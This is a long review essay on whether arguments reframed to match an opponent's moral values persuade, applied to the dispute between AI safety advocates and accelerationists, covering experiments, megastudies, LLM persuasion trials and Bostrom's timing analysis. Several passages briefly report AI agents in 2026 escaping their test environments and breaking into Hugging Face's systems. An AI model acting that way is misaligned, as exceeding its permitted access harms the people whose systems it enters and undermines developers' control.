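| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness: the military helps the disadvantaged | Loyalty and authority: the military unites the nation | 306 | 0.52 |
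| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic | Fairness: equal treatment | 261 | 0.58 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty, as above | A history of skiing | 261 | 0.52 |
| English as the official language | Liberals | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | A history of neckties | 278 | 0.42 |

The study of same-sex marriage is more informative than the first two because it compared the reframed argument with a text about skiing, which contained no argument. A reframed argument can persuade people more than the usual one simply because the usual one annoys them, but here it was also more persuasive than the skiing text. The study of official English also measured people's values directly. Participants who gave fairness a high priority moved by 0.48 points, while those who gave it a low priority did not move reliably in either direction.

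Half a point on a five-point scale is a lot for one short article, and there are reasons to doubt that the true effects are that large. The estimates are very uncertain. When the patriotic argument is compared with the reading on the history of skiing, the plausible range for its effect runs from 0.02 to 1.02. The researchers asked for opinions immediately after the reading, presented no counterargument, and did not check whether the change lasted. Later, much larger tests weakened these findings. The "conservatives" were again close to the centre, at roughly 4.7 to 4.9 out of 7, whereas an accelerationist official or an advocate of a worldwide halt is far from the middle of the AI dispute.

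### Why a reframed argument might persuade

Feinberg and Willer give three explanations for why moral reframing works. They favour the one that people may find it hard to dismiss an argument they see as resting on their own deep convictions. In the study of same-sex marriage, conservatives said the patriotic argument resonated with their values more than the equal-rights argument did, and this rating statistically accounted for the difference in their support.

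The military study suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the fairness article changed what liberals believed about the military. Liberals who read it were more likely to agree that the military reduces inequality, and those who agreed were more willing to fund it. If the technique works this way, it persuades mostly through the premise that links the value to the conclusion, and a speaker without a good linking premise can't make up for it by using the audience's moral vocabulary.

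A second explanation is that an argument in familiar terms takes less effort to follow, and people tend to think well of what they understand easily. In a study by Kidwell and colleagues, conservatives found reframed appeals for recycling clearer and easier to relate to, and these ratings accounted for their greater willingness to recycle. The third is that the audience takes the speaker for an insider and so trusts them more, as Wolsko and colleagues found with environmental appeals.

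All this evidence comes from people's ratings of a message they have just read. Someone who likes an argument will probably also say that it is clear, fits their values and comes from a sensible person, so these ratings may be effects of persuasion rather than causes. The explanations also lead to different advice. If reframed arguments work because they match the audience's values, the speaker should work on the premises. If they work because they are easier to understand, the speaker should cut jargon such as "alignment" and "existential risk". If they work because the audience trusts an insider, the choice of messenger matters most.

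### A safety advocate argues from liberty

Suppose a safety advocate wants an accelerationist to support a law that forbids companies to run a model above a certain capability, even internally, until independent testers have confirmed that the company can control it and shut it down. The advocate's own reasons are probably that the model could kill everyone and that many researchers are worried. An argument from liberty would run like this:

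1. Nobody should have to live under a power that they can neither remove nor escape.
2. An AI system that outperforms people at practically everything, and that nobody can shut down, would be such a power.
3. Without a law, companies are likely to build one.
4. The law would make this much less likely, without giving the government a comparable power.

Most accelerationists who care about liberty would grant the opening principle. An e/acc adherent who thinks the growth of intelligence is good in itself might not, since they may not mind machines taking charge. Liberty is then the wrong value for that listener, and the speaker should go back to the second step of the procedure. The claim about a system that nobody can shut down is nearly true by definition, so few people would dispute it.

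A techno-optimist would dispute the prediction that companies are likely to build such a system. The safety advocate can point to the AI agents that in 2026 broke out of the bounds their developers had set. The techno-optimist can answer that the developers noticed and reported this, which is how engineers normally find and fix faults. Breaking out of a test is evidence that control is imperfect, but it doesn't settle whether anyone will lose control permanently.

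An open-source defender would attack the last premise, the one about government, by arguing that whoever certifies the testers decides who may build AI, and that a large company with many lawyers will pass more easily than a start-up. People who value liberty notice this sort of danger quickly, so appealing to liberty makes the premise harder for the safety advocate to defend. The advocate can improve the law, perhaps by exempting small models or having several competing testers. Working out these changes might be the most productive part of a conversation, because the opponent would be helping to design the rule.

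But the argument from liberty doesn't address how likely losing control is. Suppose the accelerationist puts the chance at one in 10,000 and the safety advocate puts it at one in five. The accelerationist can fully agree that permanent rule by a machine would be the worst tyranny in history, and still think a law with definite drawbacks isn't worth passing to prevent something so unlikely. Appealing to liberty has changed how bad the outcome seems to the accelerationist, but the two sides never disagreed much about that.

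A speaker can sometimes choose a value that makes the argument depend on a less contested fact. With an accelerationist who cares about growth, the safety advocate might argue that a serious AI accident would lead to harsher rules than any now proposed, and that modest safeguards would help prevent one without slowing growth much. Accelerationists can accept this without believing in extinction, as long as they think that an accident could kill many people and that Congress would overreact. They would dispute that modest safeguards would prevent the accident, and they might add that the safeguards would encourage Congress to regulate more.

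### An accelerationist argues from lives lost to delay

Now suppose an accelerationist wants a safety advocate to oppose a one-year pause on training more capable models. Appeals to winning, greatness or the free market would not persuade most safety advocates. An argument about preventing deaths is a better choice, since alignment researchers scored high on compassion in the AE Studio survey. The accelerationist could cite the figure of 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

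1. We should choose the course on which fewer people die.
2. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths.
3. A pause of one year would delay this by a year, at a cost of up to 62 million lives.
4. The pause would not reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to save as many.

Some safety advocates would reject the first premise because it leaves out people who do not exist yet. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so these advocates would accept a long delay for even a tiny reduction in the risk. This objection is probably less common than an accelerationist might expect, given that only a minority of effective altruists in the AE Studio survey put the long-term future first.

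Others would question whether a pause delays cures for as long as it lasts. Companies could keep using existing models for medical research during the pause, and new drugs need trials no matter how capable their inventors are. If half the benefit still arrived on time, the loss from the pause would be half as large.

Most safety advocates, though, would dispute the claim about how little a pause achieves, and a rough calculation shows why the shared value can't settle the matter. If a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A one-year pause that results in 62 million deaths is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

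A safety advocate who thinks a one-year pause would cut the risk from 20% to 18% expects it to save 160 million lives, far more than would be lost because of the delay. An accelerationist who puts the whole risk at 0.1% expects it to save at most 8 million, even if the year's research removed the danger completely. Both accept the same value and the same death toll, and each is right to reject the other's conclusion given their own estimate of the risk. Talking more about the sick and the dying won't settle this, so they would do better to discuss why their estimates differ and what a year of research would accomplish.

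An accelerationist could argue instead from other dangers that AI might reduce. Bostrom suggests that a well-behaved superintelligence could help countries avoid war and defend themselves against new biological weapons. This fits the concerns of a safety advocate who worries about any threat to human survival. The advocate would dispute that AI lowers these risks overall, because a system that can design a vaccine might also help somebody design a virus. Even if AI did lower them, they would have to be large in the next few years to justify hurrying.

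### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who has followed AI for decades, spoke in September 2025 at a conference in Washington for American conservatives who stress nation, tradition and religion. About 1,200 people had registered, including Trump administration staff. He concluded that governments should shut down all development of superintelligence worldwide, and that society should treat the people building it as pariahs.

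Miller chose five things that national conservatives care about (survival, education, work, marriage and religion) and argued that superintelligence would ruin each. He spent little time on extinction because many people he talks to seem strangely unconcerned about it. For the rest of the talk he assumed that humanity survives and the industry's best hopes come true. In that future, he argued, nobody would have a job, machines would replace husbands and wives, and AI tutors would raise children on the values of Californian programmers. He also compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and called superintelligence a false god.

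Miller cleverly avoided the dispute over the probability of catastrophe, which the argument from liberty cannot get past, by granting that humanity would survive. But he needed other factual premises. The most important was that superintelligence would do every job better than any person, including jobs that do not exist yet, so that families would live on welfare for ever. A conservative economist would attack that premise. Another was that China would stop too, once both countries saw that they were racing towards the same disaster. That premise brings back the dispute over probability, because a government that doubts the danger has no reason to stop.

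Miller was also a suitable messenger. He introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. By his own account the talk went well, with good questions, many conversations over the three days and follow-up interviews, including one with the *War Room* programme of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. When he published the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader congratulated him but thought it would be rather manipulative to play on fears of atheism and genetic engineering that Miller might not share. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades, was now agnostic, and had no objection to gradual genetic improvement. The exchange raises the question of whether it is honest to argue from values one does not hold.

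Neither the interviews nor the conversations are evidence that anyone changed their mind. Many of the politicians at the conference already distrusted the technology companies, and Senator Josh Hawley gave a talk there about AI and unemployment. Miller probably gave people who half agreed with him better reasons and more energy, much as the abortion canvassers in Maine may have done. He did nothing to open a conversation with accelerationists, whom he described as members of a cult. A technology investor in the audience would have been told they were a traitor and an apostate. Miller also endorsed hostility to immigrants and secular people. The 2015 studies had warned that, as a side effect, a speaker who borrows the other side's values may strengthen them for use on other issues.

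### AE Studio and Republican policymakers

AE Studio, the company behind the survey of alignment researchers, set out a different approach in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which it published soon after Trump won the November 2024 election. Its staff had spent months talking to Republican congressional staff, representatives of the House task force on AI and think tank researchers. They argued that America should lead the world in AI, that an AI outside American control would threaten the country as much as a Chinese one, and that the government should therefore fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

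AE Studio changed what it asked for as well as the reasons it gave. It told conservatives that alignment required neither slower progress nor an end to open-source models, and it opposed restrictive regulation. Most of the alignment researchers in its survey wanted a pause or a dramatic slowdown, but the proposal included neither, so an accelerationist could sign it without conceding anything. That may be sensible politics, but its success would be little evidence that reframing can win support for a slowdown. The company also had a stake in the conclusion, since it does the neglected kinds of alignment research that it wanted the government to fund. It acknowledged this and said it had at first been reluctant to push for that research.

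The weak premise is that safety research makes AI systems more capable as well as safer. If it does, anyone who wants America to win should fund it, but if it slows development or reduces performance, wanting America to win becomes a reason to cut it. AE Studio acknowledged this, writing that many of its ideas would be more plausible if researchers found techniques that improved both safety and performance, and that it expected Republicans not to tolerate large costs.

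The company reported that the policymakers were receptive. It said that once they understood how little anyone knows about what happens inside an AI model, they began to propose measures themselves, including Pentagon planning and more money for the government's AI safety institute. The staff found it helped to explain the technology before asking for anything, to give examples of poor security at AI companies, and to approach policymakers as real conservatives. They advised others against "feigning allegiance" and said the effort needed more genuine conservatives. No independent observer recorded these meetings, so it is impossible to tell whether the policymakers were persuaded or only politely interested.

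Readers on LessWrong responded mostly to the strategy. One called it perhaps the most important idea about alignment in a while. Another agreed that appeals to the good of the whole world sound naive in Washington, and recommended presenting any international agreement as serving American interests. A third doubted that the party most hostile to China was a promising partner for ending a race with China. Much of the discussion then turned into a quarrel about transgender people and pronouns, after a reader raised the subject as a reason so few conservatives joined the community.

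Later events give some support to the third reader. AE Studio had judged Trump likely to be sympathetic because he had described very advanced AI as frightening, but in 2026 he called the companies' warnings a hoax and spoke of AI mainly as a contest to win. He might have done so whatever anyone said to his party's staff. Still, safety advocates who appeal to national strength can expect the other side to do the same, and "we must not lose to China" is easier to use as an argument for speed than for caution.

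### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper argues in the opposite direction, using the safety side's concern with survival to make a case against long delays. He was an unusual person to make it, because his book *Superintelligence* (2014) had persuaded many people to worry about AI. He compares developing superintelligence to a heart patient's decision about dangerous surgery, and objects to the comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table, but will die of the disease without the operation.

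Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone at once is *x*, launching it immediately lengthens the average life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

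The choice is different when people can wait for the technology to become safer. The next table shows some of the optimal waiting times from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in the variant where people value later years somewhat less.

| Yearly fall in the risk through safety research | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch | Never launch |
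| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A safety advocate can accept all of Bostrom's values and still use the right-hand columns of his table to argue for a very long pause. Under those values, someone who thinks the risk is 80% and that safety research is nearly stuck should want to wait 76 years. Bostrom's summary advice is to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. That is good advice only for people with milder assumptions about risk and safety progress.

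The model also overstates the harm of short pauses. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant one in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. With the lower number, the best short delays would be somewhat longer.

The accelerationist reading of the paper spread easily. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, shared the abstract. In *Import AI 445*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) headed his summary with the idea that superintelligence could save lives "so we should go for it", though he added that a pause near the end might make sense. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom had written that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also described as relatively attractive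 a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions. Sacks told frightened companies to do something similar in 2026.

The paper met a good deal of hostility from the safety side. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom counts Bostrom among the people who have influenced him most, yet calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom set out to weigh the interests of living people like him, so their disagreement is at least partly about how likely AI is to kill those people.

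Forum readers attacked other premises. One noted Bostrom's admission that ordinary medical progress against ageing could justify waiting up to 50 years, and complained that he never asked how likely such progress was. Others wondered why he now considered only living people, when his 2014 book had ended by giving priority to reducing existential risk. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not call this stance correct or say he endorses it all things considered.

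That reply brings the paper close to an argument from concessions, which a speaker builds on premises the opponent accepts, whether or not the speaker does. But many of his opponents had not accepted the premise that only living people count, and some had learned from Bostrom to reject it.

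## How much a value-matched argument persuades

The gains in Feinberg and Willer's 2015 experiments were roughly 10 to 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a large shift for one short article. Researchers have since tested similar messages on tens of thousands of people and mostly found gains of a few points or none. The tests of arguments about AI are smaller, and they recruited members of the public, who probably change their minds more easily than people whose careers are tied to the dispute.

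### Larger tests of climate messages

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first tested three highly cited strategies in five smaller studies with 3,216 participants in total, and found limited evidence that the strategies persuaded people. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans in a single experiment, a design known as a megastudy. This design uses the same kind of participants and the same questions for every message, so one message can't look better than another just because its inventors gave it an easier test.

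The journal had accepted the researchers' plan in advance, so they had little reason to search the data for an impressive result. Voelkel was not a hostile investigator, since he and Willer had run the 2019 study of the Democratic candidate who talked about patriotism.

Six of the ten messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. Those six used a mixture of strategies, so the 1-to-4-point range shows what short messages can achieve in general, not the effect of moral reframing in particular.

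Voelkel and colleagues found little difference in how much messages persuaded each political party, but a message that works by fitting its audience's values should persuade one party much more than the other. A defender of value-matching can reply that party is a poor guide to what a person values, and that Reinero and colleagues found modest gains when they matched messages to each participant's top value. Perhaps matching helps slightly when the speaker knows a person's values, but hardly at all when the speaker guesses them from party.

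Moral appeals did better in another megastudy. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, invited behavioural scientists to submit ways of encouraging people to campaign on climate change, and tested 17 of them on 31,324 US residents. Feinberg and Willer were among the co-authors. The team recorded opinions, promises and some real behaviour. Participants could write a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered, and give money to an environmental organisation.

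The purity message described America's natural monuments as pristine and sacred and warned that pollution was tainting them. Compared with no message, it raised financial support, a combined measure of donations and promises to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels, by 6 points. Among Republicans the gain was 7 points (plausible range 2 to 11), and most of the other messages had little effect on them. The purity message also raised actual donations more than any other message did, by 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

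A message that called environmental protection patriotic had its largest effect on letter writing. About 41% of people who saw no message wrote a letter. The patriotic message raised the odds of writing one by 27%, which brings the share to roughly 47%. The message also appeared to increase financial support, but that effect was no longer statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

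These are the best results for moral reframing in any of the large tests, and the purity gains held up under several checks, including one for participants who dropped out partway. But the experiment compared the purity message with no message, not with a care message of the same length and format, so it shows that the message persuaded people but not that it did so because it matched their values. The text also appealed to national pride, and participants had to write about whether America's natural world should stay pure. Putting the case in their own words may have persuaded them more than reading did.

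The writing exercise might also explain why only one of the two megastudies found an increase in donations, since a few minutes of writing demands more of participants than a short text does, but nobody has shown this. It is also unclear how long the gains lasted. Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to measure whether the effect had faded.

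The most consistently effective message in their experiment told people that climate campaigns had succeeded before and that taking part would make them happier. It made no special appeal to conservative or liberal values. It raised public campaigning, such as promising to attend a march, by 10 points and political action by 6, although the purity message came close enough on both that the difference could be chance. Many people who worry about AI may doubt that anyone could slow it down, so safety advocates might motivate them more with evidence that governments have controlled other dangerous technologies than with an appeal to a better-chosen value.

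A smaller experiment, reported in *Green and Good?* (2024), tested value-matching more directly by measuring each person's values. The 715 US adults filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and then read a general statement about climate change. For five of the six groups, the statement continued with an argument based on one of the five moral foundations. Participants whose values matched the argument were no more likely to support climate policies than those who read the statement alone.

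People who gave care a low priority rated the care message as less effective than the plain statement, and people who gave loyalty a low priority rated the loyalty message the same way. Liberals also rated the loyalty message as less effective, while conservatives were indifferent to it. A poorly chosen value may therefore weaken an argument more than a well-chosen one strengthens it. Conservatives who read the fairness message also became less willing to mix with people who disagreed with them about the environment, although very liberal readers became more willing.

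With about 120 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points. Almost two thirds of participants were liberals, and average support for the policies was above 5 out of 7 to begin with, which left limited room for it to rise. The experiment is therefore better evidence against effects as large as those reported in the founding studies than against small ones.

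### Moral reframing against plain information

In the largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 British adults to discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight instructions on how to argue. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

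The model shifted opinions by 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.60 points when told to present plenty of facts and evidence. The advantage of asking for information averaged 2.29 points across the studies. An instruction to connect the position with the listener's core moral values and one modelled on deep canvassing both did significantly worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

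The simple instruction was quite effective, so a method can do worse than it and still persuade people. A language model is also a poor substitute for the canvassers in Maine, because it has no life of its own to talk about and no friend who faced a hard decision, and participants knew they might be talking to a machine. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to instruct an AI model than about how persuasive a sincere person can be when appealing to the same values.

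Another possible explanation for the poor result is that a model that spends its replies on shared values probably has less room for facts. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and found that instructions that produced more of them tended to persuade more. Each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. If the model did run short of room, the appeals to values did no harm except by displacing facts.

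This fits Feinberg and Willer's study of military spending, where the reframed article also seems to have worked mainly by changing what people believed. A safety advocate arguing from liberty should therefore mostly present evidence that companies are likely to build systems they cannot shut down. A paragraph about the importance of freedom will do little to persuade someone who already values it.

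The same experiments tested whether knowing the listener helps. In some conversations the model was given the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it, and some models were also trained on details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. The models did not receive anyone's scores on the moral foundations, but a person's written reasons usually reveal a good deal about what they value. This weakens the case for asking people about their values first, at least if the speaker's only aim is to change a rating, though someone who also wants to understand the other side has further reasons to ask.

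Anyone who uses AI to write a fact-filled argument should check it carefully. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors do not seem to be why people were persuaded, because telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. Participants seldom knew enough to notice false claims, but an accelerationist who works in the industry would notice many of them and would probably then discount the accurate ones too.

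### What a shift of 1 to 4 points means for an audience of 100

Suppose a safety advocate speaks to 100 people, 50 of whom already support a law requiring licences for the most powerful AI models. If the speech has the same effect as the successful messages that Voelkel and colleagues tested, between 51 and 54 people will support the law afterwards, and at least 46 will still oppose it. The speaker could not detect this change from the stage, and an organiser counting a show of hands might easily miscount by as much.

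That example treats support as a yes-or-no question, but researchers often measure it on a scale. An average shift of 3 points out of 100 can then arise in different ways. In an audience of 100, everyone might move by 3 points, so that a person who rated the law 30 now rates it 33 and would still vote against it. Or six people might move by 50 points, which would make them worth talking to again, while the other 94 stay where they were.

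The change probably also shrinks with time. In the British experiments, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift one month after talking to GPT-4o. If the effect of a speech fades at the same rate, a gain of four people would shrink to one or two after a month.

Reframing also helps less than these figures suggest when a speaker already has a usable argument. If the ordinary argument would win over two people and the reframed one three, reframing gains one person. Voelkel's finding that party made little difference suggests that the advantage is often about that small.

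Shifts of this size can still matter a great deal in mass politics. Among 250 million adults, 2 points is 5 million people, which would make an inexpensive campaign well worth running. Such shifts matter much less to someone preparing to meet a single official. On these figures, one well-matched message probably wouldn't change the official's position, and the speaker would do better to plan for several meetings or a smaller request.

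### Reframed arguments for using AI in healthcare

The earliest of these AI studies tested arguments that an accelerationist might use. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that conservative Americans trusted AI less than liberals did for consequential tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or driving a car. Conservatives saw these uses as riskier, which statistically accounted for their lower trust. Castelo and Ward then tried to win conservatives over by reframing.

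In one experiment, 400 Americans read one of two short articles in favour of AI in healthcare. The purity article argued that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, and the fairness article argued that it would give people more equal access to good care. The researchers then recruited only conservatives for a second experiment and used a stronger reframed text, which added that innovation is the American way and that keeping Americans healthy is a patriotic duty. The table shows average support for using AI in healthcare, where higher numbers mean more support.

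| Participants | Argument from conservative values | Argument from liberal values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, first experiment | 7.07 | 7.90 |
| Conservatives, first experiment | 6.76 | 6.51 |
| Conservatives, second experiment | 6.23 | 6.26 |

Reframing made no reliable difference to conservatives in either experiment. The only clear effect was that liberals were less supportive after reading the purity article than after the fairness one. Because every participant read one argument or the other, Castelo and Ward could not tell whether talk of infected people had put liberals off or talk of equal access had won them over. Either way, an accelerationist who used the purity article instead of the fairness one with a mixed audience would lose support among liberals and gain none among conservatives.

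The samples were small. After exclusions, the second experiment had 188 participants, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The purity message in Goldwert and colleagues' megastudy raised financial support by about half that much, so an experiment of this size would often miss such an effect. The two averages were nearly identical, which rules out a large advantage for reframing but not a small one.

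The experiments also predate ChatGPT and concerned specific tools such as diagnostic software. A conservative who distrusts a medical program may feel differently about a race with China to build superintelligence. An argument about that race would more naturally appeal to national strength, which the text about patriotic duty and healthcare only touches on.

### Which warnings about AI the public finds compelling

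Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared warnings that a safety advocate might give. They believe AI could cause human extinction, but argue that talking about extinction does not mobilise people. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. Each participant saw sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

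Messages about jobs did best on average, closely followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. Extinction came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it describes extinction as the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. This result is the closest the survey comes to value-matching, because both groups may care more than others about national security.

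Forced choices of this kind rank messages but don't show how persuasive any of them is. Jobs could still have come first and extinction last whether all 18 messages had persuaded people or none had. The ranking also depends on the wording, since each theme had only three messages. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero, the middle of the scale.

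Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction did poorly because people are reluctant to think about death and have difficulty grasping exponential growth, but the survey tested neither explanation. Participants may simply have thought extinction unlikely, which would be a disagreement about the facts rather than a failure of communication. The survey also predates the agent breakouts of 2026, which may have made the danger seem less remote.

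Even the best themes may not lead people to support a particular policy. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A safety advocate who wants independent testers to check the most powerful models would also need to explain how the tests would protect anyone's job. Otherwise, the audience may become more worried about AI but ask for something else, such as unemployment benefits. Changing the subject from extinction to jobs goes further than moral reframing because it may change what people conclude as well as their reasons.

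Other tests show how much persuasion depends on a believable example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see their reaction to each part. The first script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei's own warnings as the reason to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

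Between the two rounds, full details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. People who had considered talk of future catastrophe conjecture now took it seriously. Several compared the incident with films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because Engagious had admitted in the new script that the danger sounds like science fiction.

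The script worked with both conservatives and liberals, and its main change was to replace an appeal to authority with a fact. That fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found about information. The conservatives' reaction also shows that a messenger's expertise counts for little with an audience that distrusts him. A conservative may hear a warning from the head of an AI company as a bid for attention or favourable rules, as Sacks has said in public.

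Values mattered more in discussions of what the government should do. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy, but they grudgingly accepted specific measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of serious incidents and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. In the first round, participants supported the proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A safety advocate might therefore win support for a modest law without settling the argument about extinction.

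Some conservative men worried that America would bind itself while China did not, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. This is encouraging for safety advocates who want a global halt or slowdown, though the evidence is a handful of people in a focus group. Liberals supported the measures, but some expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly.

The groups also heard a techno-optimist script, but they did not believe its promises of rapid gains in health, food production and economic growth, or see AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. Andreessen's camp would not regard this as a fair test, because Engagious was looking for a message in favour of safety rules and rewrote the safety script in response to the first round. Accelerationists might also have produced a better script if they had been able to revise theirs.

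The memo gives no sample sizes or scores, and focus groups are small. Engagious also changed several things between rounds, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The second groups may have reacted to any of these changes, or to news they had read in the meantime. The Hugging Face story probably made the difference, since participants spoke about it directly, but a controlled experiment would be much stronger evidence.

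Some organisations have tested value-based arguments more explicitly, although on a different danger, biased AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three surveys of 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023 that tested messages on this topic. Three of the messages appealed to fairness, rights and justice, and all three mentioned Black, Brown and low-income communities as those whom AI harms most. These messages rely mostly on values that liberals stress, as did the environmental appeals that Feinberg and Willer analysed in 2013.

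### From the public to committed advocates

None of the experiments described here set out to recruit members of either camp in the AI dispute. Most participants were paid to answer online surveys on a topic the researchers had chosen, and many had probably given it little thought before. An e/acc adherent or an alignment researcher has thought about AI for years, has public statements to stay consistent with, and may have colleagues and an employer who would object to a change of mind.

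Committed people also know most of the relevant facts already. The most effective instruction in the British experiments worked by giving participants a lot of information, and the account of the Hugging Face incident had its effect on people who had never heard of it. Sacks has certainly heard of the breakouts, so a safety advocate who describes the incident to him is telling him something he has already fitted into his own view. To change his mind, the advocate would need to show him new evidence or a flaw in how he explains the evidence he already has.

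Persuasive conversations can also move people who start out opposed. In the British experiments, they shifted people who initially disagreed with the model's position by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. People who disagree have more room to move toward the argument, which probably explains part of the difference.

Participants in those experiments rated a position on an assigned issue such as housing or taxation, and presumably few were campaigners. A voter who rates a policy 25 out of 100 and a lobbyist who has fought it for ten years both count as opponents, but only the voter is likely to reconsider after nine minutes of conversation. *Green and Good?* gives one possible reason for its own null result: climate change had become so divisive that many participants may have made up their minds long before. Almost everyone who argues about AI for a living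 has probably made up their mind long ago too.

Advocates may also recognise the technique. A member of the public who reads that gay couples are patriotic Americans has little reason to wonder who chose those words, but many people in the AI dispute follow research on persuasion and read each other's strategy documents. AE Studio used a public forum to publish its plan for approaching conservatives. An official who had seen it might discount the next appeal to American leadership from someone worried about AI. But a committed opponent who sees that the speaker has tried to understand their values might respond with more respect than a paid survey participant would. These experiments provide no evidence about which reaction is more common.

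Testing reframed arguments on the camps themselves would be difficult because the camps are small. An experiment that gave half its participants a reframed argument and the other half an ordinary one would need about 1,200 people to reliably detect a shift of 4 points, assuming that opinions vary about as widely as they do on most political questions. Berg and colleagues surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, and an experiment with that many people could reliably detect only shifts of about 12 points or more.

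Researchers could do better by asking each participant's opinion both before and after they read the argument. Committed people tend to give stable answers, so a change would be easier to see, and 125 participants might be enough to detect a shift of 5 or 6 points. That would show whether gains as large as those in the 2015 experiments are possible among alignment researchers. A gain of 1 to 4 points would still be too small to detect.

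## What material offers and symbolic gestures do in disputes over sacred values

Most participants in the persuasion experiments had little at stake in the issues they read about. Ginges, Atran and their colleagues recruited people who had a great deal at stake, including Israeli settlers who might lose their homes under a peace treaty and Palestinian refugees who would have to give up their claim to return to theirs. They studied how such people respond to offers of money for something they regard as sacred, and whether a gesture with no material value works better.

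### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Some offers are insulting in themselves. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that people treat a sacred value as infinitely important and refuse even to compare it with ordinary goods, because the comparison itself violates the value. Someone who works out a fair price for a friendship has already failed as a friend, even if they refuse every offer.

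In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. Some read that he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. This is a taboo trade-off, because it sets a life against money. Others read that he had one liver for two equally sick boys. Tetlock calls this a tragic trade-off, because both sides are sacred. The experiment also varied what Robert chose and how long he thought about it. The table shows the participants' average outrage at him on a scale from 1 to 7.

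| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: he kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Money or Johnny: he saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or another boy: he saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny or another boy: he saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Thinking for a long time made Robert look worse when money was involved, even if he saved Johnny in the end, but better when he had to choose between two children. If a negotiator offers money for something sacred, the other side's supporters may therefore resent their own leaders for considering it.

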